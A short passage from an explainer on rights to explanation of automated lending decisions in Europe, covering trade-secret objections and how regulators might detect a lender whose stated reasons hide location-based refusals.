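| "Your location. We would have approved you in the north with the same income." | Acceptable | Probably acceptable |

A European company can object that a full answer would reveal trade secrets. It must then give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The person could therefore receive a true but incomplete answer.

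Neither duty ensures that an explanation is true. Most of the southerners the lender refuses do have low incomes, so an official who read only their notices would find nothing odd about "your income is low". To catch the lender, the official would also have to test the model.
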